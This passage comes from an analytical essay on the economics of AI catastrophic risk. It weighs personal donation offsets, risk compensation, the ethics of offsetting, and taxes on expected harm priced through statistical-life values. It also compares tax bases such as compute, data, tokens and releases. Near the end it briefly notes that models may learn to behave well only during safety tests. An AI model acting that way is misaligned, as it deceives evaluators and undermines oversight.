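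Another participant objected that an employee who gives to causes she believes in still has a reason to earn as much as possible, and therefore to do whatever the company asks. This person suggested that staff give nearly everything they earn above about $100,000 to a random, ineffective charity. That would protect their judgement better than a normal donation, but it wouldn't be an offset, because the money would do almost nothing to reduce the risk.

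In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, Bailey says that while considering a safety job at a leading AI company, he promised to donate everything he earned there beyond what a less lucrative job would have paid. This removes his personal financial reason to stay, but he might still stay in order to give more. The promise also doesn't affect other reasons some people stay in a job, such as status or colleagues.

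Safety work can also speed up AI development. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they rate highly. RLHF began partly as safety research, but one participant argued that it had sped up the race to build more powerful AI, because a model that does what people ask is also a better product.

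Another participant replied that researchers had to see what advanced systems look like before they could make them safe, and that people who avoid all capabilities work will also avoid most useful safety work. The first participant agreed that the two kinds of work overlap, but saw this as a reason to slow both and give society more time to prepare. They disagreed mainly about whether early experience with powerful models is worth having less time to prepare. We can't settle this from RLHF's record, because nobody knows how AI would have developed without it.

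For offsets, the size of RLHF's net benefit matters more than whether RLHF was worthwhile overall. If $100 of research removes 10 units of risk but adds 8 by making AI more capable, the donor has removed only 2 units and needs to give $500 to offset 10. If the research adds 12 units, giving more increases the risk. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends looking at the balance between safety and general capabilities for this reason. Donating to "safety causes" in general involves no such check.

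### When developers respond to safer systems

Even research that only improves safety can prevent less harm than expected if developers respond by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. In the classic example, Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) presents a simple model of how an AI company might do the same.

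In the model, the company chooses a level of capabilities, C, measured by how much the company values the result if nothing goes wrong. Others have already done an amount of safety work, S. The constant k is how much better the company thinks life without AI is than a catastrophe, which counts as zero. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), so it falls with more capabilities and rises with more safety work. The company maximises:

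expected value = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

For each unit, a small increase in C raises the second part by a proportion of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of 1/S. The company stops adding to C when the two proportions are equal, at C = S − k. So when others do one more unit of safety work, the company adds one more unit of capabilities.

If k is zero, the chance of survival is about 37%, however much safety work people do. If k is above zero, as it is for anyone who prefers life without AI to extinction, more safety work can make survival less likely. The table sets k to 1. The last two columns also assume that the company gains nothing from raising capabilities above 3.

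| Safety work (S) | Capabilities, no limit | Chance of survival | Capabilities, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

With a limit, safety work first makes things worse and then better. Trammell compares this with aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly, so fewer people would die in crashes than do now. Once planes were safe enough for mass travel, further improvements cut the number of crashes per flight, because passengers gain little from reckless flying.

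The worst result therefore depends on two conditions. The company must prefer life without AI to a catastrophe, and fear of a catastrophe must be holding it far below the capabilities it would otherwise choose. A commenter doubted that the second condition held, since developers seemed to be going almost as fast as they could. If so, they couldn't speed up much in response to safety work, and it would still reduce risk. Trammell agreed that there wasn't much restraint in 2024, but expected more once AI offered enormous benefits together with large risks. A developer that holds back a finished model because it's too dangerous fits the second condition well, and safety research might lead it to release the model.

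Trammell doesn't claim that risk compensation is large for AI. He notes that many studies of other dangers found little or none, and that safety measures usually reduce risk at least somewhat. Even when people respond by taking more risks, they often take time to do so, and risk is lower in the meantime. If developers took enough extra risk to cancel half the benefit of safety research, an offset would need to be twice as large, and if they cancelled all of it, no offset of this kind would work.

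He advises favouring research that makes systems already close to release safer without making far more dangerous ones more attractive to build. He also suggests policies that combine better safety with a cap on capabilities, and tests that warn developers about risks they have underestimated. The commenter added that much technical safety work already helps developers reach a common view of the danger, which could stop the least worried from going ahead alone.

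Competition creates a related problem. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that careful companies will adopt new safety methods and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and take the lead. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The author concludes that more money should go to lobbying for rules that bind everyone.

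The argument relies on safety methods being costly and on reckless companies refusing even the cheap ones. The author admits that the first assumption is perhaps the weakest, since customers and investors may prefer safer companies and a serious accident could set a reckless company back. A method that makes models safer and cheaper to test should spread without any law. But the argument is reasonable for expensive precautions, and a donor who funds research into those might do better to fund advocacy as well.

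### Cancelling a risk and compensating a victim

Some participants in the LessWrong discussion rejected offsets altogether. One wrote that no payment could make up for building something that ends the world, and another compared the idea to letting people offset murder. The person who proposed the donations replied that few people consider capabilities work comparable to murder.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, discussed the murder comparison in *Ethics Offsets* (2015). He first saw nothing wrong with a traveller taking an unnecessary flight if she pays to remove at least as much carbon as the flight emits. A reader called Ben A objected that she could buy the offset and also stay at home. Alexander answered that by this reasoning she would end up spending her whole income on offsets, so it made more sense to set aside a generous share for improving the world and spend the rest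 freely.

Alexander then imagined a millionaire who wants to kill someone he dislikes. Charities could save a life for about $3,340 at the time, so the millionaire donates a hundred times that, $334,000, to be safe. He also pays for the wasted police time and compensates the frightened neighbours. Alexander's best remaining objection was that the millionaire would be crossing a line that less scrupulous people might then cross too.

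In *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017), Alexander discussed the philosopher Amanda Askell's answer. She argued that a society in which people behave immorally and then pay for it would be terrible to live in, and that someone who gets used to offsetting wrongs will probably do more harm than someone who tries to avoid them. She thought people may offset trivial wrongs at most. Alexander agreed that one can offset carbon emissions but not the bombing of a city.

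By that standard, a chatbot subscription looks more like the flight, and leading a project that might kill everyone looks more like the bomb. But in Alexander's murder case, the victim dies whatever the millionaire gives. If an AI researcher's donation really lowered the chance of catastrophe by as much as her work raised it, nobody would face a higher chance of dying. The murder comparison is much stronger against someone who builds dangerous AI and donates to a malaria charity, because the donation leaves the added AI risk in place.

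In *The public and private morality of climate change*, Broome (2013) separates duties of justice, which people owe to particular individuals, from the duty to make the world better. He argues that a person's emissions harm others and are therefore an injustice, which she can avoid by offsetting them. On this view, a donation to a more effective charity might do more good than the offset, but it would not prevent the injustice.

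Orri Stefánsson objected that a carbon offset may protect different people from those the emissions harm. Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, replied that changing who suffers harm is different from making anyone's prospects worse. *Another Shake of the Bag* compares emitting and offsetting to shaking the bag in a lottery before someone draws a ball, which may change whose ball comes out but leaves everyone's chances the same. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* argues that even an offset that protects only some of the people at risk meets part of what the emitter owes them, so she has a stronger reason to offset than to donate to a charity that does more good.

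Stefánsson's objection matters less for human extinction, because everyone alive faces the risk and benefits from reducing it. It matters more for smaller disasters. If a chatbot helps criminals attack a hospital, research that makes extinction less likely doesn't protect the patients. A donation also can't cancel a risk the donor creates this year if the research it pays for takes ten years.

Barry and Cullity think that the kind of carbon offset matters. In their view, emitting carbon is often acceptable if the emitter removes the same amount from the air, because this leaves the air as it was. It typically isn't acceptable if she instead pays to prevent someone else's emissions. Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks*, doubts that this difference matters so much. If it does, AI offsets are harder to justify, because nobody can take back a published discovery, and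 a donor who pays others to prevent harm seems closer to someone who pays to prevent others' emissions.

*Demand offsetting* (Christiano, 2021) proposes a cleaner kind of offset for people who eat eggs but object to factory farming. A farmer treats hens well, sells their eggs as ordinary eggs and receives a certificate for each one. Someone who eats an ordinary egg buys a certificate, so she adds one egg to demand and one humane egg to supply, and factory farms have no reason to produce more. This cancels her effect before any hen suffers, and if everybody did the same, all eggs would be humane. Christiano put the price of a certificate at 25 to 50 cents, and estimated that covering all American eggs at the lower price would cost $25 billion a year, or $76 per person.

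Christiano contrasted this with offsets that pay for persuasion. Alexander had considered a meat-eater who gives $1,000 to vegetarian advertising and, at $10 to $50 per convert, persuades 20 to 100 people to give up meat for a year. Christiano thought this ethically weaker because other people make the sacrifice. The same objection applies to a ChatGPT customer who keeps her subscription and pays for lobbying that would restrict everyone's.

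The closest equivalent to a humane egg certificate would be to pay another customer to give up an identical subscription. If that person would otherwise have kept it, OpenAI's revenue stays the same. Someone who values ChatGPT at $22 a month and pays $20 for it might stop for $3, so this offset could be cheap. But it would be hard to check that the person had intended to keep subscribing. To offset their own work, a capabilities researcher would have to pay an equally able colleague to leave the field, and the employer could hire a replacement.

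Compensation, by contrast, leaves the risk in place and pays the people who bear it or suffer from it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, asks what society owes to people who suffer severe harm from risky but useful activities, such as driving. If a chatbot empties someone's bank account, compensation could repair most of the damage, and the victim would probably prefer it to a donation to AI safety. After an extinction there would be nobody to pay, so an offset for that risk has to prevent the deaths.

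## Pricing a tax by the harm expected

A tax on expected harm starts from the damage a catastrophe would do, whatever it might cost to prevent. The simplest way to estimate that damage is to count lives:

expected harm = probability of catastrophe × number of people killed × value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount of money per death avoided that people or governments accept when they trade money against small risks of death, so nobody has to put a price on certain death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value is $10 million.

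American agencies use these values to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. *How large should an extinction bounty be?*, a page on the Extinction Bounties website, which proposes fines for building dangerous AI, lists $12.5 million at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, $13.7 million at the Department of Transportation and about $10 million in today's money at the Environmental Protection Agency.

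If each life is valued at $10 million, a 1% risk of killing all 340 million Americans is $34 trillion of expected harm, more than the United States produces in a year. If Tetraspace's 20,000 researchers were responsible for all of it, each would owe $1.7 billion. Americans are about 4% of the people at risk. For all 8.2 billion people, Extinction Bounties puts the harm at $820 trillion, or $41 billion per researcher. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction comes to $82 billion. The site's author thought the larger sums were far too big to impose on any company.

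Instead of using the American value everywhere, the tax could use a separate estimate for each country, based on what people there pay for safety. Those estimates are lower in poorer countries, where people have less to spend, so the tax would charge less for endangering Kenyans than for endangering Canadians.

### How much Jones would spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asked how much society should spend on making advanced AI safer, assuming that somebody will develop it.

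Jones began with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, so similar spending might be justified. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. People could also protect themselves from Covid by staying at home, which would not protect them from a dangerous AI.

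His second argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). That sum protects the rest of someone's life, perhaps 40 years, so it is more natural to spread the cost over time. Spread over two decades, it is roughly 5% of GDP a year.

That is the value of removing the whole risk, and money may not be able to do that. In the baseline version of Jones's model, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. Half of this risk would remain however much people spent, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. If x is total spending, measured in years of GDP:

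risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^x

The risk is 1% if people spend nothing on reducing it, 0.75% if they spend one year's GDP and 0.625% if they spend two. They should keep spending until another dollar would do them more good spent on themselves. Jones calculates that, under his baseline assumptions, they should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time.

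| Assumption | Baseline | Lower value and best spending | Higher value and best spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 1% | 0.5%: 8.3% of GDP | 2%: 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 20%: 5.9% | 80%: 20.8% |
| Part of that share removed by a year's GDP | 50% | 20%: 7.2% | 80%: 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million: 8.3% | $15 million: 20.2% |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5: 16.9% | 20: 10.2% |

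Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values for these assumptions. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026).

In the other third of the runs, the best amount to spend on safety was zero, either because the risk was tiny or because money did little to reduce it. A tax wouldn't always be zero in those cases, because people building a dangerous AI expose everyone else to the full risk even if nothing can make it safer.

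However, the baseline figures seem inconsistent. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and cut each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones appears to value a life in years of consumption but measure spending in ten-year periods, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. Under his assumption about how much a year's GDP would reduce the risk, even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best spending in the baseline would be zero. Most of his simulations would probably also give zero if he used the same units for both.

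Jones's broader claim that society spends too little on AI safety could still be right. In slides from August 2025, he called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion. Counting only American lives, that would be worth spending if it lowered the risk from 1% to 0.997%. Safety research may well be that effective, since Jones chose a pessimistic figure for how effective spending would be. But the argument then depends on how well safety research works, which can't be determined by valuing lives.

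### Why the tax is so much larger than the offset

The tax of $1.7 billion per researcher covers the whole risk, while Tetraspace's $45,000 offset is a yearly charge. Spread over the ten years in Jones's model, the tax is $170 million a year, still almost 3,800 times the offset.

The two figures can both be right because one is the expected harm and the other is the cost of preventing it. On these numbers, $1 billion a year of safety work would prevent $3.4 trillion a year of expected harm. If prevention were that cheap, the right policy would be to fund it, whoever paid, and to tax only the remaining harm.

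If each extra $10 million a year of safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk, it is worth buying more until the next $10 million prevents only $10 million of harm. That happens when the remaining harm is $1 billion a year, and getting there would take about $8 billion a year of safety work. The tax on the remaining harm would be $50,000 per researcher, close to Tetraspace's figure, but someone would also have to pay for the safety work. If developers paid, that would add about $400,000 per researcher.

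If repair is as expensive as Jones assumes, almost all the harm remains and the tax stays near $170 million per researcher. The total would be $3.4 trillion a year, about seven times the highest estimate of what the world spent on frontier AI in 2025. No developer could pay that, so the tax would work as a ban. The same 1% risk could justify a charge that a large company could easily pay or one that would close the industry, depending on the cost of repair.

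### Small risks and large ones

People reveal how much they value avoiding small risks when they buy safer cars or take dangerous jobs for higher pay. Scaling these values up works poorly for large risks, because people can't pay more than they have.

Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) gives an example in which survival is worth 1,000 times a person's consumption and the chance of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.5%. Multiplying these figures values avoiding the catastrophe at five times her consumption. Weitzman instead valued it at about 83% of her consumption, because each dollar she gives up hurts more as she gets poorer.

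The table applies his formula to Jones's figure for the value of a life, 180 times a year's consumption. Each amount is a share of one year's consumption, paid in full that year.

| Risk of death | Simple multiplication | Most a person would pay to avoid it | Least a person would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 15% | 22% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 47% | 947% |
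| 1% | 180% | 64% | No sum is enough |

The methods give similar figures for small risks, so the usual value of a life is a reasonable guide to the harm from one developer adding a 0.01% risk. They give very different figures for the whole industry if its risk is 1%. The choice between the last two columns depends on who holds the right, as in Coase's bargaining over smoke. If developers may impose the risk unless others pay them not to, the relevant sum is the most people would pay to avoid it. If people have a right not to be exposed to it, developers owe them the least they would accept for bearing it, and above a certain risk no payment is enough. Spreading payments over a lifetime would raise that limit but not remove it.

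### Disagreement about the probability

Expected harm is proportional to its probability, so if two estimates of the risk differ tenfold, the taxes based on them will too. Jones cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, of more than 2,500 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The researchers' median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, so a change of wording could double the tax. The average estimates were above 10%.

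Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is higher still. A commenter in a forum discussion started by Chris Leong called the risk very low, by which they meant at least 1 in 1,000. If the risk is spread over ten years, the tax on American lives alone would be $17 million a year per researcher for a 0.1% risk and $4.25 billion for a 25% risk. These estimates don't all refer to the same event or period, so the estimators may disagree less than it seems.

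A government that trusted all the experts equally should use their average, because a high estimate adds more to expected harm than a low one takes away. But a few people who think catastrophe is likely can raise the average, as a few high results did in Dickens's calculation. If 90 experts say 1% and ten say 90%, the average is almost 10%, and a developer could fairly object that most of its tax bill was due to ten people's estimates.

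### People not yet born

The estimates so far leave out everyone who would have been born if humanity had survived. Jones tested what happens if society counts one future population as large as today's. He valued a newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, so the harm tripled, from $34 trillion to $102 trillion in the American example. The best level of spending in his baseline rose from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

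In a draft paper, *Incentives for the Long-Term(ist)*, the philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo argues more generally for adding long-term costs to the price of a product "according to our best estimates". A forum reply quoted the paper's abstract after Ramiro (2022), in *Is there any research on internalizing x-risks or global catastrophic risks*, asked whether anyone had tried to build catastrophic risks into prices, as economists have done with carbon.

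Charging companies now has a clear advantage when the victims come later, because people who don't exist yet can't bargain, vote or sue. It also corrects for corporations discounting future costs at higher rates than society should, as Greenfield and Partnoy (2025) argue they do in *The Externality of Discounted Externalities*. A $1 trillion loss in 30 years is worth $57 billion today at a discount rate of 10%, but $552 billion at 2%. If the government calculates the charge at 2% and collects it now, the company's own discount rate no longer affects how much of the harm it pays for.

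"Best estimates" help less when the number of future people is the main uncertainty. If humanity might otherwise have a trillion descendants, each valued at $10 million with no discounting, the expected harm from a 1% risk of extinction is $100,000 trillion. This is about 120 times the expected harm to people now alive, and the number of descendants affects the tax far more than anything engineers could learn about AI. A government could avoid the problem by charging only for harm to living people and treating the result as a minimum. Jones thinks harm to living people is already enough to justify large sums.

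### Disasters too rare to measure

Weitzman is best known for his dismal theorem, which shows that expected harm can be infinite. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $10 billion. If each tenfold larger loss is a hundred times less likely, the next adds $1 billion, the one after that adds $0.1 billion, and the total approaches about $11 billion. But if each tenfold larger loss is only ten times less likely, each adds another $10 billion and the total grows without limit. Statisticians say the probabilities in this second case have a fat tail.

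Weitzman showed that a fat tail can appear even when the underlying probabilities make extreme outcomes look very unlikely. People have to use limited data to estimate how widely outcomes vary, and they see too few extreme events to rule out much worse ones. In his model, as disasters get larger, the damage to welfare grows faster than their probability falls, so expected harm has no limit unless the economist imposes one. He did so by putting a value on the survival of civilization, and admitted that the answer then depended on a number nobody knows.

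Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and doesn't apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. The infinite version seems to fail for human extinction, at least if only living people count, because the loss can't exceed 8.2 billion lives, or $82,000 trillion at $10 million per life. Multiplying that by a small enough probability gives an ordinary sum.

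Weitzman's practical advice fits AI better. He objected to treating a small probability as zero just because it is imprecise. He worried less about asteroids than about the climate, because astronomers know much about orbits and past collisions. He included "runaway computer systems" in a list of possible disasters but thought climate change was more pressing. By his test, AI is closer to climate change than to asteroids, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the probability of one.

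Some climate economists, including Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz, would avoid estimating damages by choosing a limit on warming and setting the carbon price needed to meet it. A government could likewise choose a maximum acceptable risk from AI and raise the charge until developers stayed below it. It would no longer need to value lives or estimate how many people will live in the future. But it would need a way to measure the risk, which is much harder than measuring warming.

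### Benefits that developers don't collect

A full account would also credit developers with the good AI does for people who don't pay for it. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. If Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation were 2% of the value it will create, other people would gain $73.5 trillion. That gain would outweigh the expected harm from a 0.08% chance of killing everyone on Earth, but not from a 1% chance.

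Anthropic's true contribution is probably much smaller. If Anthropic stopped, rival companies would provide many of the same benefits a little later, so society would lose those benefits only in the meantime. A developer's share of the harm can be smaller for the same reason.

Jones (2023) asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. His answer depended mainly on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has a ceiling.

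In one version of the model, AI carries a one-time risk of extinction but otherwise either raises growth from 2% to 10% a year or makes everyone infinitely rich at once. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth yields a figure of only 7.1% because Jones assumes that a year of life today is already worth six years' consumption. When γ is 2, infinite wealth raises that value only from six to seven. The gain is one-seventh of the total, or about 14%. Ordinary growth would eventually deliver half of that gain anyway, which leaves about 7%.

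Longer lives change the result because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra wealth does. If AI halved the death rate, people might reasonably accept a risk of more than one in four. Giving more weight to the future can raise this limit, because counting descendants increases the benefits as well as the harm, since they would live longer too. In a case with infinite wealth, half the death rate and very little discounting, the limit was above 90%.

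Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than his table allows. But poorer people might accept more risk, because extra money benefits them more.

Some people use the possible benefits of AI to argue against slowing down at all. In Leong's discussion, a contributor called Matthew defended Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate jobs, by arguing that faster AI would bring medical and economic benefits sooner to people alive today. Leong compared this to picking up pennies in front of a steamroller.

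Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year and that AI could halve this. Delaying such an AI by one year would then lead to the deaths of roughly 0.5% of people, so the delay would save lives on balance only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. That would be hard if the risk were 1%, but easy if it were 20% and researchers knew how to use the time. The estimate of lives lost to delay also depends on AI halving the death rate, which no system has come close to doing.

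Jones left delay out of his model. *'The AI Dilemma'* (TomHoulden, 2024), a forum post named after Jones's paper, added the option of a pause. According to a correction in August 2025, the original code had missed the best solution in some cases, and a pause was worthwhile in those cases after all.

### When to net the benefits against the harm

A government that counts both the harm from AI and the benefits developers aren't paid for could tax the harm and subsidise the benefits separately, or it could charge only the difference. The two approaches can lead to different behaviour.

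Suppose a project brings other people $10 billion of benefits and $6 billion of expected harm, and a $1 billion precaution would cut the expected harm to $1 billion. If the government pays the developer the net $4 billion as a flat subsidy, the developer has no reason to take the precaution, because it gets the money either way. If the government instead pays $10 billion for the benefits and charges a tax equal to the remaining expected harm, the developer spends $1 billion on the precaution to save $5 billion in tax. Society then gains $8 billion from the project instead of $4 billion.

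Harm and benefit should therefore have separate prices whenever a developer can reduce the harm without losing the benefit. Better security around a model, for example, makes theft less likely without making the model worse at medicine. When the two can't be separated and the only choice is whether to build the system, the decision should depend on the net figure. If a project does $10 billion of good and $6 billion of harm that nobody can prevent, it should go ahead, and taxing the harm without paying for the benefits could stop it.

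How often the benefits can be separated from the risks depends on the kind of AI. Jones points out that an AI able to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity, so the net figure may be hard to avoid for a very general system. In his 2025 slides, he raised the possibility of focusing on narrower AI, such as systems for medical research. A government could subsidise narrow systems for the cures they produce and tax general ones for the risk they add, if it could tell the two kinds apart.

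## What to charge for: researchers, computing power, data, tokens or releases

Once a government has estimated the expected harm from AI, it has to decide what to charge for. Nobody can meter risk directly, so the charge has to fall on something that tends to rise with it. The choice matters because developers will cut back on whatever the government charges for. In the factory example, a tax on furnaces gave the owner no reason to fit filters.

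*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) sets three conditions for the base of a tax meant to change behaviour. The base should closely follow the harmful activity, officials should be able to check it against records, and the company should still be able to reduce it. It also helps to ask how a company could dodge the charge and what it would do instead of the taxed activity.

### Researchers

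Tetraspace's charge fell on researchers, who are easy to count because companies keep payrolls. But headcount is a poor guide to risk, since ten people with a huge data center may add more risk than a hundred people without one. A charge on capabilities researchers alone would also depend on job titles, which are unreliable because capabilities and safety work overlap. At $50,000 per researcher, a company that relabelled 1,000 engineers as safety staff would save $50 million a year.

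A charge per researcher would also reward companies for replacing people with AI. If a laboratory halved its research staff and AI agents kept the work going at the same pace, it would pay half as much without halving the risk. The risk might even rise, because fewer people would be checking the work.

Companies pay payroll tax on workers but get tax breaks for buying equipment, which Senator Elizabeth Warren calls "a tax penalty for hiring human beings", according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Warren calls for taxing AI industry to 'invest in people'*. A charge on researchers would add to that penalty in the industry where replacing people may be most dangerous.

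### Computing power

Training a leading model takes a huge number of arithmetic operations on expensive chips, mostly in large data centers whose operators already record who uses them. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) prefer a different tax but concede that computing power may be easier to audit. They note that the European Union's AI Act and an executive order by President Biden both used the computing power spent on training as a rough sign of a model's abilities and risk.

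Faivre and Cen argue that a tax should fall on customers when the harm grows with use, and on production when the harm is hard to reverse. Extinction is irreversible, so their argument is another reason to tax training.

The main weakness of taxing computing power is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. As Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, this shrinks the tax base. If the computing power needed for a given model halved every year, a $100 million tax on training it would fall to $12.5 million after three years, although the model would be just as dangerous. The government could double the rate each year to compensate, but it would need a good estimate of how fast training methods were improving.

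The tax would also encourage developers to look for ways to use less computing power. Once those methods spread, more groups can afford to train a dangerous model. Safety research uses the same chips, so a flat tax would fall on it too unless the government exempted it. An exemption would bring back the problem of deciding which work to label as safety research.

A government would probably exempt small training runs, but Faivre and Cen call size thresholds brittle because companies can restructure to stay below them. How much companies gain by doing so depends on how the exemption works. Suppose the tax is $1 million per unit of computing power, and runs of up to 100 units are exempt. If larger runs owe tax on every unit, going from 100 units to 101 costs $101 million, and many developers will stop at 100. If they owe tax only on the units above 100, the extra unit costs $1 million. A developer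 could still try to train several 100-unit models and combine them, so it would be safer to give each company one yearly allowance covering all its runs.

### Data

Soon after the release of GPT-4, two entrants in a hackathon on AI governance proposed a tax on training data, mainly to slow progress towards AI as capable as humans. They worried that a flat fee per byte would punish harmless projects that use a lot of data, such as medical imaging. So they multiplied the data by the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model:

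tax = rate × parameters × bytes of training data − allowance

In their example, the charge is $1 billion for a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text. At the same rate and with no allowance, the charge is 73 cents for a small model that detects skin cancer, with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images. They chose the $1 billion, about 200 times the cost of the training run, as an illustration and did not derive it from an estimate of harm.

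They preferred a tax that rises in proportion to model size over one that rises ever more steeply. Suppose a government sets a prohibitive $1 trillion tax on models of a size it believes dangerous, and someone then builds a model with the same abilities but half the parameters. A proportional tax on the new model would still be $500 billion, while a very steep one might fall almost to nothing.

This proposal is close to a tax on computing power. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a piece of text, often part of a word), so multiplying parameters by data gives a rough measure of the computing power used. The two measures differ when a developer trains repeatedly on the same data or lets a model learn from its own attempts at a problem. Both methods use computing power without adding to the original dataset, so a data tax would push developers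 towards them.

Data is also harder to count. The 45 terabytes in the example probably refers to raw text before filtering. Faivre and Cen estimate that GPT-3, which has as many parameters as the model in the example, was trained on about 240 billion unique tokens, or roughly one terabyte. Using that figure would cut the $1 billion tax to about $21 million.

### Tokens

Irwin and colleagues would tax the tokens that customers pay for. At a rate of 10%, a company that bills a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. They would exempt small companies and sales to other businesses. The money would go to the customer's country, so countries without AI companies would get a share.

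They worry that companies would underreport tokens, since there are several valid ways to divide the same text and some models generate hidden reasoning that customers never see. They propose three stages of auditing:

1. The cloud company that runs the model checks the reported tokens against its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, the auditor charges for the average number of tokens that this type of model uses.
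3. If that fails too, the developer must show outside auditors how the model generated its answers.

Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has solved the technical problems in the first two stages, so for now only the most intrusive stage would work. The first stage is also weak when the developer owns the cloud company, because the developer would be checking itself. A business that runs an open model on its own machines has no cloud company to check it. For those cases, Irwin and colleagues suggest researching international registries of advanced chips.

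They compare their token tax with a tax on computing operations. If a developer halves the operations needed to write 1,000 tokens of website code, the tax on operations also halves, although the code replaces just as much human work. They say the token tax would stay the same, which is true of a fixed sum per token, but they propose a percentage of the customer's bill. If competition forces the developer to pass on its savings, that tax halves along with the price.

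A fixed tax per token would avoid this but could encourage people to use more powerful models. Suppose a task takes a million tokens on a small model, for $1, or 100,000 tokens on a powerful one, for $1.20. Without a tax, the customer chooses the small model. A tax of $1 per million tokens raises the prices to $2 and $1.30, so she switches to the powerful one. A 10% tax would instead raise them to $1.10 and $1.32, and she would stay with the small model.

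Irwin and colleagues designed their tax for economic risks, such as lost government revenue and falling living standards, and it suits those much better than catastrophic risks. Most tokens sold are harmless. An AI agent that helps build its successor inside a laboratory may be much more dangerous, but no customer buys its tokens, so the tax would not apply to it.

The US Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) shows how a government could tax this internal work. The proposed tax on data centers' revenue would also cover companies that use their own data centers and so record no sale. For the largest operators and customers, the government would estimate a minimum taxable revenue from the data center's costs plus a normal profit. If a data center cost $100 million a year to run and the markup was 10%, the company would owe tax on at least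 $110 million. A tax on computing power could use the same rule.

### Releases and dangerous capabilities

A charge per release would be simple to administer because the leading companies release few major models. But it would encourage companies to keep powerful systems for their own use, where outsiders can't study them, or to call a new model an update. The charge would be most useful against dangers that begin with public access, such as criminals using a model to attack hospitals.

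A government could also test each model for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and base the charge on the results. This comes closest to taxing the risk itself rather than the activity that creates it, because a developer that made its model safer would pay less.

Faivre and Cen consider a milder version that gives tax relief to companies whose models do well on safety benchmarks. They warn that companies might pass the tests without reducing the risk much. A developer could train a model on questions like those in the test, or submit it without the tools that make it dangerous. Models may also learn to behave well only during tests. Outsiders would have to run the tests, because if companies ran their own, the most honest and thorough company would pay the most tax.

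| What the government counts | Does it follow the risk? | Can officials measure it? | How to avoid the charge | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Weakly, and less as AI does more research | Yes, apart from job titles | Relabel staff | Replacing people with AI agents |
| Training computing power | Fairly well, until methods improve | Yes, in large data centers | Split training runs | More efficient training |
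| Data and model size | Somewhat less well | With difficulty | Reuse data | Learning from the model's own attempts |
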